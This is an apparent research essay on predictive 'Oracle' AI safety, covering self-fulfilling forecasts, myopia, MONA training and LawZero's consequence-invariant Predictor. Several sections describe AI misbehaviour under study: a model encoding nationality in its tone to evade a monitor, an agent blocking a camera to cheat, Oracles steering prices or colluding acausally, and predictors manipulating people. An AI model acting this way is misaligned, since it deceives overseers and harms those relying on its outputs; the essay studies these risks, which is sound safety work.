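One objection is that the predictions will be less accurate. They would leave out readers' reactions, as a counterfactual oracle's answers do, and also the system's other effects on the world. Without the system, its chips and electricity would be used elsewhere and its engineers would have different jobs. A forecast of power demand in the town that hosts its data centre might therefore omit the data centre, even if it is the town's largest customer.

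A system's forecasts can still have effects when the system takes no account of them. Those effects show up in the data the system later learns from, so an earlier version could influence a later one without either version modelling the connection.

A system can predict its own effects without choosing its answers to bring those effects about. Suppose the bank asks what would happen if it published a forecast of 0.4, and if it published 0.8. An honest Predictor answers 0.5 and 0.7. It needs to understand its own influence to give these answers, but it doesn't need to prefer either result. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument for their "disinterested" Predictor depends on this distinction.

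Separating knowledge from choice is a good answer to the accuracy objection when the question specifies what the bank will publish. If the bank only asks where the share price will end, the Predictor still has to choose which forecast investors will see, and the separation gives it no way to do so.

### Myopia as partial blindness

A myopic Oracle optimises only the score of its current answer. It takes no account of the answer's consequences unless they affect whether that answer is correct.

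In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a myopic predictor as one that makes each prediction as good as it can, instead of choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Language models predict text one short piece at a time. A non-myopic model might start a story with a character who recites the alphabet, because the next few lines would then be easy to predict. A myopic model would do this only if the alphabet was the most likely continuation. The researchers add that a purely predictive model of this kind wouldn't "turn the world into a supercomputer" to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

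A non-myopic Oracle's behaviour towards its clients may depend on how it is scored. Rubi and Johannes point out that an Oracle that maximises its total accuracy would seek a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would seek as few questions as possible. Suppose an Oracle forecasts prices and gets 1 point whenever a forecast is within five euros of the actual price. It might give up a 60% chance of a point today to attract a client who will ask a hundred easy questions. If it instead loses the squared error of each forecast, a new question can lower its score but never raise it, so it might give a terrible forecast to drive the same client away.

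A myopic Oracle does neither, because it optimizes only its score on the current question. For the same reason, it won't distort its June forecast to make its May forecast come true.

A myopic system may still try to make its current forecast come true. The Oracle that prints 1 to reduce its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.20 is perfectly myopic, because it considers only one forecast.

Rubi and Johannes think this remaining influence might be small enough to be safe. A forecast fulfils itself only if readers act as it predicts, and people who learn that an action will hurt them usually don't take it. Self-fulfilling forecasts should therefore tend to describe outcomes that look good to their readers. But Rubi and Johannes acknowledge exceptions where each person does best by doing what everyone else does, such as selling shares because everyone else is about to sell. A bank run works the same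 way, so their argument gives little reason to expect safety in one of the most harmful cases.

Designers could also define myopia in terms of time, so that the Oracle optimizes only its score over the next few minutes. If forecasts that are still open count towards that score, the Oracle can raise it immediately by making them more likely to come true. If only settled forecasts count, it has no incentive to be accurate about anything beyond those few minutes.

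### Hidden incentives in training

Rewarding each answer separately doesn't guarantee a myopic system. Krueger and colleagues showed this with two "unit tests", very simple problems in which a system gets more reward overall by accepting less at first.

In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in this round and removes the uncertainty about the first number in the next.

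The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the program plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic program should still defect, because it considers only the current round.

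Standard learning algorithms almost always behaved myopically in both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Each program still learned only from its current reward or error, but large populations often adopted the long-term strategy. The outer loop favoured programs that had already benefited from their own earlier sacrifices.

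This happened even when the outer loop compared the programs after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that correlation also contributed, because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and is now benefiting from it.

To check, they tried Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. If the program's previous moves were evenly mixed, its average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would learn to defect. But the program mostly repeats its previous move. Its experience therefore contains too many rounds where it defected after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and this makes cooperation look better than it is. In three out of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

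A remedy called context swapping moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a program makes a sacrifice, another program gets the benefit. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some settings.

Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that testing a weak system can fail to reveal an incentive that will affect stronger ones.

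### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) examines what myopia could achieve in theory, using a "boxed myopic" agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads the agent's messages and types replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

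The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. It therefore has nothing to gain from power outside the room, even if it knows how to get it.

But the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it might learn the wrong model. In one model, the reward is whatever the operator types. In another, it is whatever number the computer's memory contains. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changed the number.

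Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory to simulate an episode, because simulating the room should take less memory than simulating the room and the outside world. They proved that as the penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

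The safety proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than a true one. The support for this is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment. The guarantee also holds only eventually, so it doesn't cover how the agent behaves before then. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

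The agent can also still influence the operator's judgement. An agent pursuing a high reward benefits from giving a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable as long as the agent isn't seeking power in the outside world, because people can discover the mistake and try again.

### Experiments with MONA

MONA is a practical attempt at the same idea. It rewards each step separately and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model to review loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application with the nationality removed, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.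 A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, but very little disposable income for an English teacher with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply.

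The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, except that its rewritten text earned nothing from the later decision. It scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made little difference. The pattern held across five training runs with each method.

When the researchers instead based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would decide, the model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, this time for the copy to pick up.

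In a third experiment, the agent was meant to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the results from the published data and then replaced the exact approval with approval from a trained model.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
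|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows differ sharply, but exact approval is available only in a toy world. The last row is harder to interpret. That agent probably hadn't trained for long enough, since it had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes its task may also avoid cheating only because it hasn't learned how.

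Even when MONA works, it keeps the agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

This training also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. A self-fulfilling forecast also takes only one step. An Oracle trained this way would have no incentive to cultivate easy clients, but if its reward for a forecast depended on the resulting share price, it could still gain by moving that price.

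### Correlated choices

Myopia can also fail if the Oracle considers choices that are correlated with its own. Rubi and Johannes call an Oracle "acausal" if it accounts for every way the world depends on its prediction, including what the prediction reveals about copies of the Oracle and similar systems.

Suppose an Oracle publishes a three-month forecast of a share price every month, so the June forecast appears before the May forecast has settled. The Oracle can move the price towards the May forecast by slightly distorting the June one. This lowers the June forecast's expected score by 0.01 and raises the May forecast's by 0.03.

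A myopic Oracle that reasons causally won't do this in June, because it would lose 0.01 and the benefit would go to a forecast it is no longer optimising. An acausal Oracle also optimises only June's score, but it takes into account that the same program will face the same choice in July. Distorting its forecast in June is strong evidence that it will do the same in July, which would raise June's score by 0.03. Its expected net gain is 0.02, so it distorts the forecast. The same reasoning applies every month, so the Oracle keeps steering the share price even though it optimises only one forecast at a time.

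The Q-learning program, which had no theory of choice, similarly treated the rewards that usually accompanied cooperation as if cooperation had caused them.

Oracles with different owners could cooperate in the same way. Two counterfactual oracles can't influence the outcomes they are scored on, but each can use its public answers to make the other's outcomes more predictable. If their reasoning is similar enough, each may expect the other to help if it does. Sharing a random number generator would prevent this too.

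Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoners by default. But when forecasts don't affect outcomes, an Oracle gives the same answers whether or not it is a causal reasoner, so accurate forecasts in those cases are no evidence that it is one.

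## Training that is invariant to consequences

Different kinds of Oracle can give identical forecasts, so designers may learn little from watching an Oracle about why it answers as it does. LawZero's proposal therefore puts its main condition on training. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor whose training never depends on the consequences of its answers, a property they call consequence-invariance.

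### A Predictor that learns from attributed claims

The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05. Q(y | x) is the probability the Predictor gives to y, assuming x is true. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions.

LawZero wants to train Q towards a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any data come in. It then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the observed data likely, and the result is the posterior. Here the hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that compute each variable from its causes, and the prior favours shorter programs. If P₀ is the prior and D the dataset, the target is

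Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so Q can only approximate it. The training loss, J, is zero for the posterior and positive for every other Predictor.

The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. It records measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and everything else as a "communication act", meaning that somebody said something at a certain time and place. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would only learn more about the people who make it.

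The Predictor also has to estimate whether the claims in its records are true. Suppose an analyst writes that the shipping company's earnings rose. Before reading this, the Predictor assigns a 50% probability to a rise. It also assigns a 90% probability to this analyst reporting a rise if there was one, and 60% if there wasn't. After reading the sentence, the Predictor should be certain that the analyst wrote it, but should assign a probability of only 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, to the rise itself. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will also keep the Predictor from absorbing the goals people express in writing, since it would treat a threat in the data as evidence about whoever made it rather than as a style to imitate.

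### No reward for what an answer causes

Learning from honest records doesn't remove the incentive to steer outcomes. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to forecast the result. One way to be right is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

The informal requirement covers the loss, the rule that updates the model, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. None of them may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its deployed answers cause, or because of what anyone predicts they will cause or wants them to cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on the results of forecasts and keeping whichever version had the lowest error after deployment. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, that kind of outer selection led programs to learn long-term strategies. Fornasiere and colleagues add that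 trainers can't optimise for anticipated future performance either.

The Predictor may still learn about consequences. Trainers can penalise it for misjudging how far a forecast of 1 would raise the share price, but they can't reward or penalise it for raising the price.

This requirement describes training code, and a developer could follow it exactly while the Predictor still acquired a preference some other way. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want to define disinterest in terms of the Predictor's answers. They build on the idea that a goal-directed system favours one of two outcomes when all else is equal. If two futures are equally probable and share the same past, swapping them should not change a disinterested Predictor's answers.

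### Swapping equally likely futures

A "world" here is a complete history, past and future. The past contains the dataset and everything that could have caused it. The future contains everything else, including the answers the Predictor's owners will release.

A relabelling, σ, matches every possible world with a world that has the same past. It also preserves the prior, so any set of worlds is as probable as the set σ maps it to. Suppose a port authority will toss a fair coin next year to decide which of two towns keeps its terminal. One relabelling reverses the result of that toss in every world. It matches a world where the first town keeps its terminal and prospers with one where the second town keeps its terminal instead, including the later effects of that result.

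A relabelling also translates statements. If y is "the first town keeps its terminal", then σy is "the second town keeps its terminal". Write σQ for the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the translated one. The definition then has three parts, which must hold for every relabelling σ:

| What is invariant | Condition |
|---|---|
| A Predictor | Q(y &#124; x) = Q(σy &#124; σx) |
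| A training objective | J(Q) = J(σQ) |
| A training process | A step from σQ to σQ′ is as probable as a step from Q to Q′ |

A Predictor that gives each town a probability of 0.5 meets the first condition. One that gives the first town 0.7 and the second 0.3 doesn't, because the two statements are translations of each other and should get the same answer.

The objective must give opposite errors of the same size the same expected loss. The Brier loss does this. For example, if the true probability for the first town is 0.5, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 both have an expected loss of 0.29. If trainers took 0.01 off the loss whenever a forecast helped the first town, the expected losses could differ. The training process must also be equally likely to make opposite corrections, so a training step must have the same chance of correcting 0.7 to 0.6 as of correcting 0.3 to 0.4.

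Bengio and colleagues require the training objective and process to be invariant to consequences, but not every Predictor that appears during training. A network with random initial weights will almost certainly make errors that lean to one side, and it may keep some of them for a long time. They require only that training not favour errors on one side.

They also argue that an objective which rewards consequences can't be invariant. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but Q₁ has a lower loss than Q₂ because its answers help the first town and Q₂'s help the second. If the towns swapped places, an objective that favours the first town would prefer σQ₂ to σQ₁. Invariance would then require

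J(Q₂) = J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁) = J(Q₁) < J(Q₂)

which is impossible, because no number is less than itself. The argument covers standard cases in which a suitable relabelling exists. How the informal and formal requirements relate in general is still an open problem.

### Why the posterior is invariant

The proof that the posterior meets the first condition takes a few lines. By definition,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

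The dataset belongs to the past, which relabellings leave alone, so D is the same as σD. The top of the fraction is therefore the prior probability of the relabelled version of "y and x and D", and the bottom is that of the relabelled version of "x and D". Relabelling preserves prior probabilities, so both equal their original values:

P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x)

The target of training therefore doesn't favour either of two futures that the prior treats alike. But the proof uses only the fact that relabellings preserve the prior, which they do by definition. It would also work for an unreasonable or malicious prior, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that we trust the prior.

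### Steering a random walk

A position z starts at 0 and moves one step right or left at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast the Predictor's owners published for that step, but always stays between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast within those limits makes itself correct, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another.

A Predictor could use this freedom to reach a target. To bring the walk to +5, it forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the position is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. The walk then reaches +5 in ten steps on average. Checking the Predictor's accuracy would not reveal the steering, because three in four steps do go right when it forecasts 75%.

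The relevant relabelling is a mirror. It flips the random bits behind each step and turns every published forecast q into 1 − q, so right becomes left. For an invariant Predictor,

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

The forecasts for a step to the right at z and at −z must therefore add up to 1, so the forecast at 0 must be 1/2.

| Predictor | Forecast of "right" at −3 | Forecast of "right" at +3 | Sum | Invariant? |
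|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to +5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.5 | No |
| Steers to 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | Yes |
| Pushes away from 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | Yes |
| Always forecasts 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |

An invariant Predictor can't steer to a target on one side, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. It can steer to the centre, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues point out. It can also drive the walk away from the centre, as long as it doesn't favour a side. If the position were a share price relative to today's, the first kind of steering would hold the price steady and the second would make it swing wildly. Investors might care about either, even though neither favours a rise over a fall.

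The posterior itself does none of this. If the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely, the posterior's forecast is 1/2 everywhere.

A second version of the example removes the exception for the centre. The positions now form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and just after deployment a random offset moves the starting point to any hour with equal probability. Relabellings can change the offset, which rotates the clock. An invariant Predictor must treat every hour alike, so it can't drive the walk to twelve o'clock or any other hour. Rotation invariance still allows it to forecast 3/4 for a clockwise step everywhere, which would keep the walk circling without favouring a destination. The rotations change only random bits, not the published forecasts, so this version doesn't need to assume that all forecasts are equally likely beforehand.

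Real outcomes are rarely symmetric in the way that positions on a clock face are. The town with the terminal has a history, a harbour and several thousand inhabitants, so no rotation turns a future in which it thrives into one in which it empties.

### Asking what a forecast would do

The Predictor's estimate and the answer that its owners release are separate variables. Bengio and colleagues write the released answer as Q̃ and treat it as an intervention. A question about the effect of publishing a forecast q for an event y has the form

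Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Each such question specifies what investors will read, so it has one right answer and the Predictor never has to find a self-fulfilling forecast.

The do( ) also stops the Predictor from treating a published forecast as evidence about the past, just as it would learn nothing about the company's accounts from a forecast that an engineer typed in by hand. An intervention in a question must therefore change only the Predictor's estimates about the future.

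Fornasiere and colleagues phrase questions about the effects of the Predictor's answers as what would happen if it gave a particular answer, even though it may give another. They say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. Trainers could teach the Predictor to answer such questions by setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Before its first release, the Predictor would have no record of how people respond to its answers, so it would have to extrapolate from how they responded to other forecasters.

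There is still a risk that errors about the future distort beliefs about the past. To prevent it, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the loss in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past contains the Predictor's answers about the data and their causes, and Q_future contains its answers about what comes later. "sg" is a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training program treat whatever is inside the brackets as a constant.

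Suppose the Predictor has learned from old forecasts that investors' sensitivity, s, is 0.5. If the bank asks about publishing 0.4, the answer should be 0.3 + 0.4s = 0.5, but the Predictor outputs f = 0.6. The loss, (f − 0.3 − 0.4s)², is 0.01. Either lowering f to 0.5 or raising s to 0.75 would bring it to zero. Ordinary gradient training does some of both, so it partly changes the Predictor's estimate of how investors behaved in the past to fit a mistaken answer about the future. With the stop-gradient, training treats s as a constant and changes only f.

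Similarly, when a simulated chain of events contains a published answer, no training signal may flow back through that answer into the Predictor. In the share example, this rule would block the slope of −0.1 that pushes a forecast from 0.6 up to 1. Bengio and colleagues offer the split loss as one way to meet the informal requirement, but they haven't yet worked out whether it also meets the formal one.

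### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts

When the bank asks simply how likely the share is to end above 100, somebody has to decide what to publish. In LawZero's design, the decision falls to the "Scaffold", the ordinary code around the Predictor. It looks for a value that the Predictor would still give after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

For the share, the only solution is 0.6. If there is no solution, the Scaffold can publish the value that comes closest to being one. That value may still be wrong by 50 percentage points, as in the earlier case of an event that happens only if its forecast is below 50%.

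If there are several solutions, the Scaffold picks one by explicit, auditable criteria, which may include the predicted risk of harm. The designers specify a harmful event, H, and a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 50% gives 0 and 90% gives about 2.2. If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

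In the example of the newspaper forecasting a bank run, H is the run, which we assume has a 20% chance of happening if the paper prints nothing.

| Self-fulfilling forecast | Change in the log-odds of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 |
| 60% | +1.79 |
| 90% | +3.58 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold can print only the 10% forecast, and the bank then survives in nine cases out of ten. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the alternative of ignoring the consequences and picking the least committal prediction about the future. For this bank that would be 60%, the forecast nearest to even odds, and printing it would triple the chance of a run.

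So Bengio and colleagues deliberately give the Scaffold the preference that designers kept out of the Predictor. Somebody still has to specify what is good, as Rubi and Johannes objected in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that H can be imperfect here, because it affects only what the Scaffold releases, not what the Predictor learns. People can also read the criterion and change it, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network's weights.

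The guardrail also depends on silence being the cautious option, which it may not be for a hospital that relies on the forecasts. Many answers that each raise the risk by less than the threshold could together raise it a great deal, so designers would also need to limit the total increase.

### What the definition lets through

A Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is perfectly invariant. Like the Oracle that values every outcome at 7, it has no preference between outcomes and is useless. Training must therefore combine invariance with an objective that rewards accuracy.

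The condition also doesn't constrain answers about future events that the past has already settled. If the company has already signed its accounts, no relabelling can change the earnings figure it will publish next week, so only the loss penalises a Predictor for giving a false figure. The condition does apply to outcomes that the Predictor's published answer can still affect, because published answers belong to the future and relabellings can change them.

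More troublingly, the definition depends on the prior. Suppose the prior in the random walk assigns probability 1 to the owners publishing forecasts that steer the walk to +5. The mirror relabelling then no longer preserves the prior, so the test excludes it. The posterior predicts the steering and reports the forecasts that cause it, yet it still counts as invariant. Bengio and colleagues note that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They rely on a broad prior that favours short descriptions, and they do not analyse deliberately engineered priors or datasets.

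The protection the definition gives also depends on which questions people can ask. In a simplified case, suppose ten equally likely settings of future chance decide whether a bank survives, and it fails under settings 1 and 2. One relabelling swaps setting 2 with setting 7. "The bank fails" then translates into "setting 1 or setting 7 comes up", and an invariant Predictor must give both statements the same probability. If it must do this for every possible swap, and its probabilities add up properly, it has to give the bank's failure a probability of 0.2, because the ten settings divide into five pairs that must all get the same probability.

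The condition applies only when a statement and its translation both belong to a fixed family of questions of limited length. In a real economy nobody has names for the settings, so most translations of "the bank fails" would be too long and strange to qualify. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. They expect protection wherever the world has a real symmetry that ordinary language can describe.

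Testing a finished system is difficult for the same reason. To expose a violation, a tester has to find a relabelling that moves the relevant events and then ask both versions of the question. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is strong, hard to certify from behaviour, and may need to be relaxed. They would rather guarantee it by construction, using a loss averaged over many questions in which each question appears as often as its translations.

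Invariance would constrain how trainers teach the Predictor about danger. They have to include enough questions about harmful events for the guardrail to work, but extra practice on one outcome but not its mirror image would break the symmetry, much as counting missed spam twice gives a spam filter a preference. In a neural network, a training step on one question also changes the answers to similarly worded questions, and the translated question may resemble quite different ones. The training process therefore seems unlikely to be exactly invariant, even if the loss is symmetrical.

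### Feedback from one training run to the next

The dataset is fixed only for a single training run. Once the Predictor is in use, its owners may record what happens and add those records to its successor's training data.

The retrained system that copied frequencies drifted towards 0.6 without representing the reason. Suppose the first two versions of the Predictor lead the bank to publish the same forecasts as that system did, 0.5 and then 0.55, with the same results. If the records include the published forecasts, the third version can infer that the true probability is 0.3 plus half the published forecast. It can then predict the effect of any other forecast. The Scaffold would still publish 0.6, but through a step that people can inspect.

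Adding such records doesn't break the rule, because the next run uses them as evidence to explain, not as a score for the Predictor that caused them. But it limits what invariance can guarantee over many runs, because the effects of the first deployment are in the past by the second run, and relabellings don't change the past. If the first Predictor somehow pushed the random walk to +5, the second would take +5 as its starting point, and training would still satisfy the definition.

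Even if each training run obeys the rule, a company could also select Predictors for their consequences between runs, by abandoning every version whose forecasts displeased its clients and building on the ones that made money. The informal requirement forbids such selection within a training process, so a developer who wanted the guarantee to last would have to treat the whole series of runs as one process.

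### Objections and replies

Before the formal definition appeared, when Bengio and colleagues published their 2025 proposal, a LessWrong commenter objected to the idea that a system which generates hypotheses would have no awareness of its situation, because a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself. The commenter also thought that, even without hidden goals, something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever the system's model of the world failed to match reality.

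The 2026 design gives up part of the disputed claim, since the Predictor has to model its own influence to answer questions about interventions. Bengio and colleagues defend the rest by arguing that serious harm would take many errors in the same direction, and that training gives no signal in favour of such a pattern. They use this argument, under further assumptions, to bound the probability of a dangerous Predictor. The commenter's worry is still reasonable, because a Predictor with a steady, symmetrical bias could hold the random walk at zero indefinitely, whether or not anything inside it should be called a goal.

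*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post, raises the possibility that the model which best fits the data is itself a consequentialist, because systems that plan towards goals are more general than collections of rules. One commenter answered that engineers make predictors by fitting models to past observations and extrapolating, not by trapping a scheming agent in a box. Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior, which is the target of training, may contain detailed models of malicious agents but has no objective concerning its own outputs. If it gave such an agent substantial weight, it would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent would do, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is a good reply for the posterior, but a network that only approximates it might work quite differently inside.

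Others doubt that a disinterested Predictor could compete with agents that run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold do these things. For example, it could search a database and pass the results to the Predictor as evidence. Any learned component that chose the searches would have to be rewarded only for better predictions. Training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection they want to avoid.

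In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described an agent built from the Predictor. It would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Such a system has preferences, so consequence-invariance would describe only part of it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that the proposal doesn't examine what would happen if it succeeded.

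### From definition to working system

LawZero announced the paper on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test them. By November, LawZero had not yet shown a working system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it planned to demonstrate its first products in 2027, with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems as the first use.

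Money is one obstacle. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero needed more computing power and more engineers. According to the interview, a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million.

It would be cheaper to continue training an existing language model with the new objective and attributed data. Bengio and colleagues say such experiments could provide evidence about the method's safety and accuracy, but their own design starts from random weights. A language model has already learned to imitate people who argue, flatter and plan, and most commercial ones have also been trained with rewards for pleasing users. Invariant training would add no new preference over consequences, but the model would start with whatever preferences it already had.

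## Whether training would produce an indifferent predictor

An indifferent training objective doesn't guarantee an indifferent system. Training compares programs only by their answers to the questions in the training data, and programs that give the same answers to all of those questions can give different answers to later ones. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

Suppose engineers train an Oracle on old records of shipping shares, from a time when nobody published forecasts. Three in ten of those shares ended above 100 euros. After the Oracle's release, investors read its forecast p, and the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p, as in the earlier example. At least four programs fit the records:

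| What the program prints | On the old records | After release |
|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody reads its forecast | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The chance if investors read a fixed guess of 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A forecast that is still correct after investors read it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The forecast with the lowest expected loss | 0.3 | 1 |

All four programs print 0.3 on the records, where nobody read any forecast, and each has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. The fourth program will steer the price as soon as its answers can affect it. Until then, its best answer is the true frequency, because no answer can change a result already in the file.

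In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes leave open whether training would produce an indifferent predictor. They think an Oracle that is blind to all of its effects would be the safest kind but is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to arrange training to make it more likely. Asking the Oracle about an imaginary world may not help either, because nobody can check those answers, so training might favour a version of that world that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

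Engineers could add records of published forecasts that moved prices, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. The Oracle would then learn how investors react, but all four programs would still fit the data. Those forecasts and their results are in the past, so the Oracle's new answer can't affect what it is scored on. Training on fixed data therefore neither rewards steering nor provides evidence to distinguish a steering program from an honest one.

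Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem in theory, because their requirement that only the Bayesian posterior has zero loss covers every question the Predictor can receive, including questions about the future. No forecast makes the share certain to rise, so the program that prints 1 would have a positive loss. They describe this as turning the usual problem of generalisation into a problem of optimisation. But nobody can calculate the posterior for questions about the future, so engineers would have to build the actual loss from a sample of questions and from checks that the answers are consistent. That loss would again underspecify the Predictor's answers to questions outside the sample.

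### Is honest reporting simpler?

If two programs fit the training data equally well, the result depends on which one the training procedure tends to find. Neural-network training seems to favour simple solutions, and honest reporting looks simple because the program only has to estimate the probability and print it. A steering program also has to work out how each possible answer would affect the outcome and compare the results. On fixed records, these extra steps use up part of the network without ever improving an answer.

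Many programs can fit the same training records, which is called underspecification. It is a common mistake to treat a steering program's fit as a strong reason to expect training to produce one. A program that predicts well in training and crashes as soon as people use it would also fit the records perfectly, but nobody expects training to produce it.

Still, "estimate the probability, then print it" is a complete instruction only if printing the number doesn't change the probability. If it does, the program also needs an assumption about what people will read, or a way to find a fixed point, meaning a number that is still accurate once it is printed. The first three programs in the table could all appear honest, and it isn't obvious which is simplest.

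An Oracle may need an extra rule to ignore its own influence. If it has a detailed model of the world, it will know how banks, newspapers and forecasts affect prices, so the rule would have to leave out the effect of its own forecasts and keep the rest. There is also no reliable measure of simplicity for large networks. A program that takes one line to describe in English might need a great many weights, and steering might add very little complexity if the network already contains a general planning routine that it uses to predict chess players and companies.

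### The argument for a goal-directed predictor

The forum argument that the best-fitting predictor may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, starts from such a routine. It has five steps:

1. Hard and varied questions favour general methods over collections of special rules, because general methods predict better.
2. A general predictor has to manage its own thinking. Thousands of times a second it selects which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop.
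3. Training shapes these decisions to improve accuracy, so together they amount to pursuing accuracy.
4. A capable enough predictor will know that people act on its answers after release. It will also be able to work out what it could achieve by manipulating them or by hacking its own hardware.
5. The natural way to extend its habits to these new options is to use them for accuracy as well.

The predictor would then prefer some outcomes to others, even though it had never steered anything in training. The argument's author treats the last step as a default assumption, not a confident prediction, and accepts that a general predictor could in principle lack this tendency.

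The last step is the weakest. The decisions in the second step are about the predictor's own calculations, and training reinforced them based on whether they improved the answer to the current question. A chess program can allocate its computing time well without any tendency to disable its opponent's computer. Skill at using computing power might extend to acquiring more of it, but the argument doesn't show that it would.

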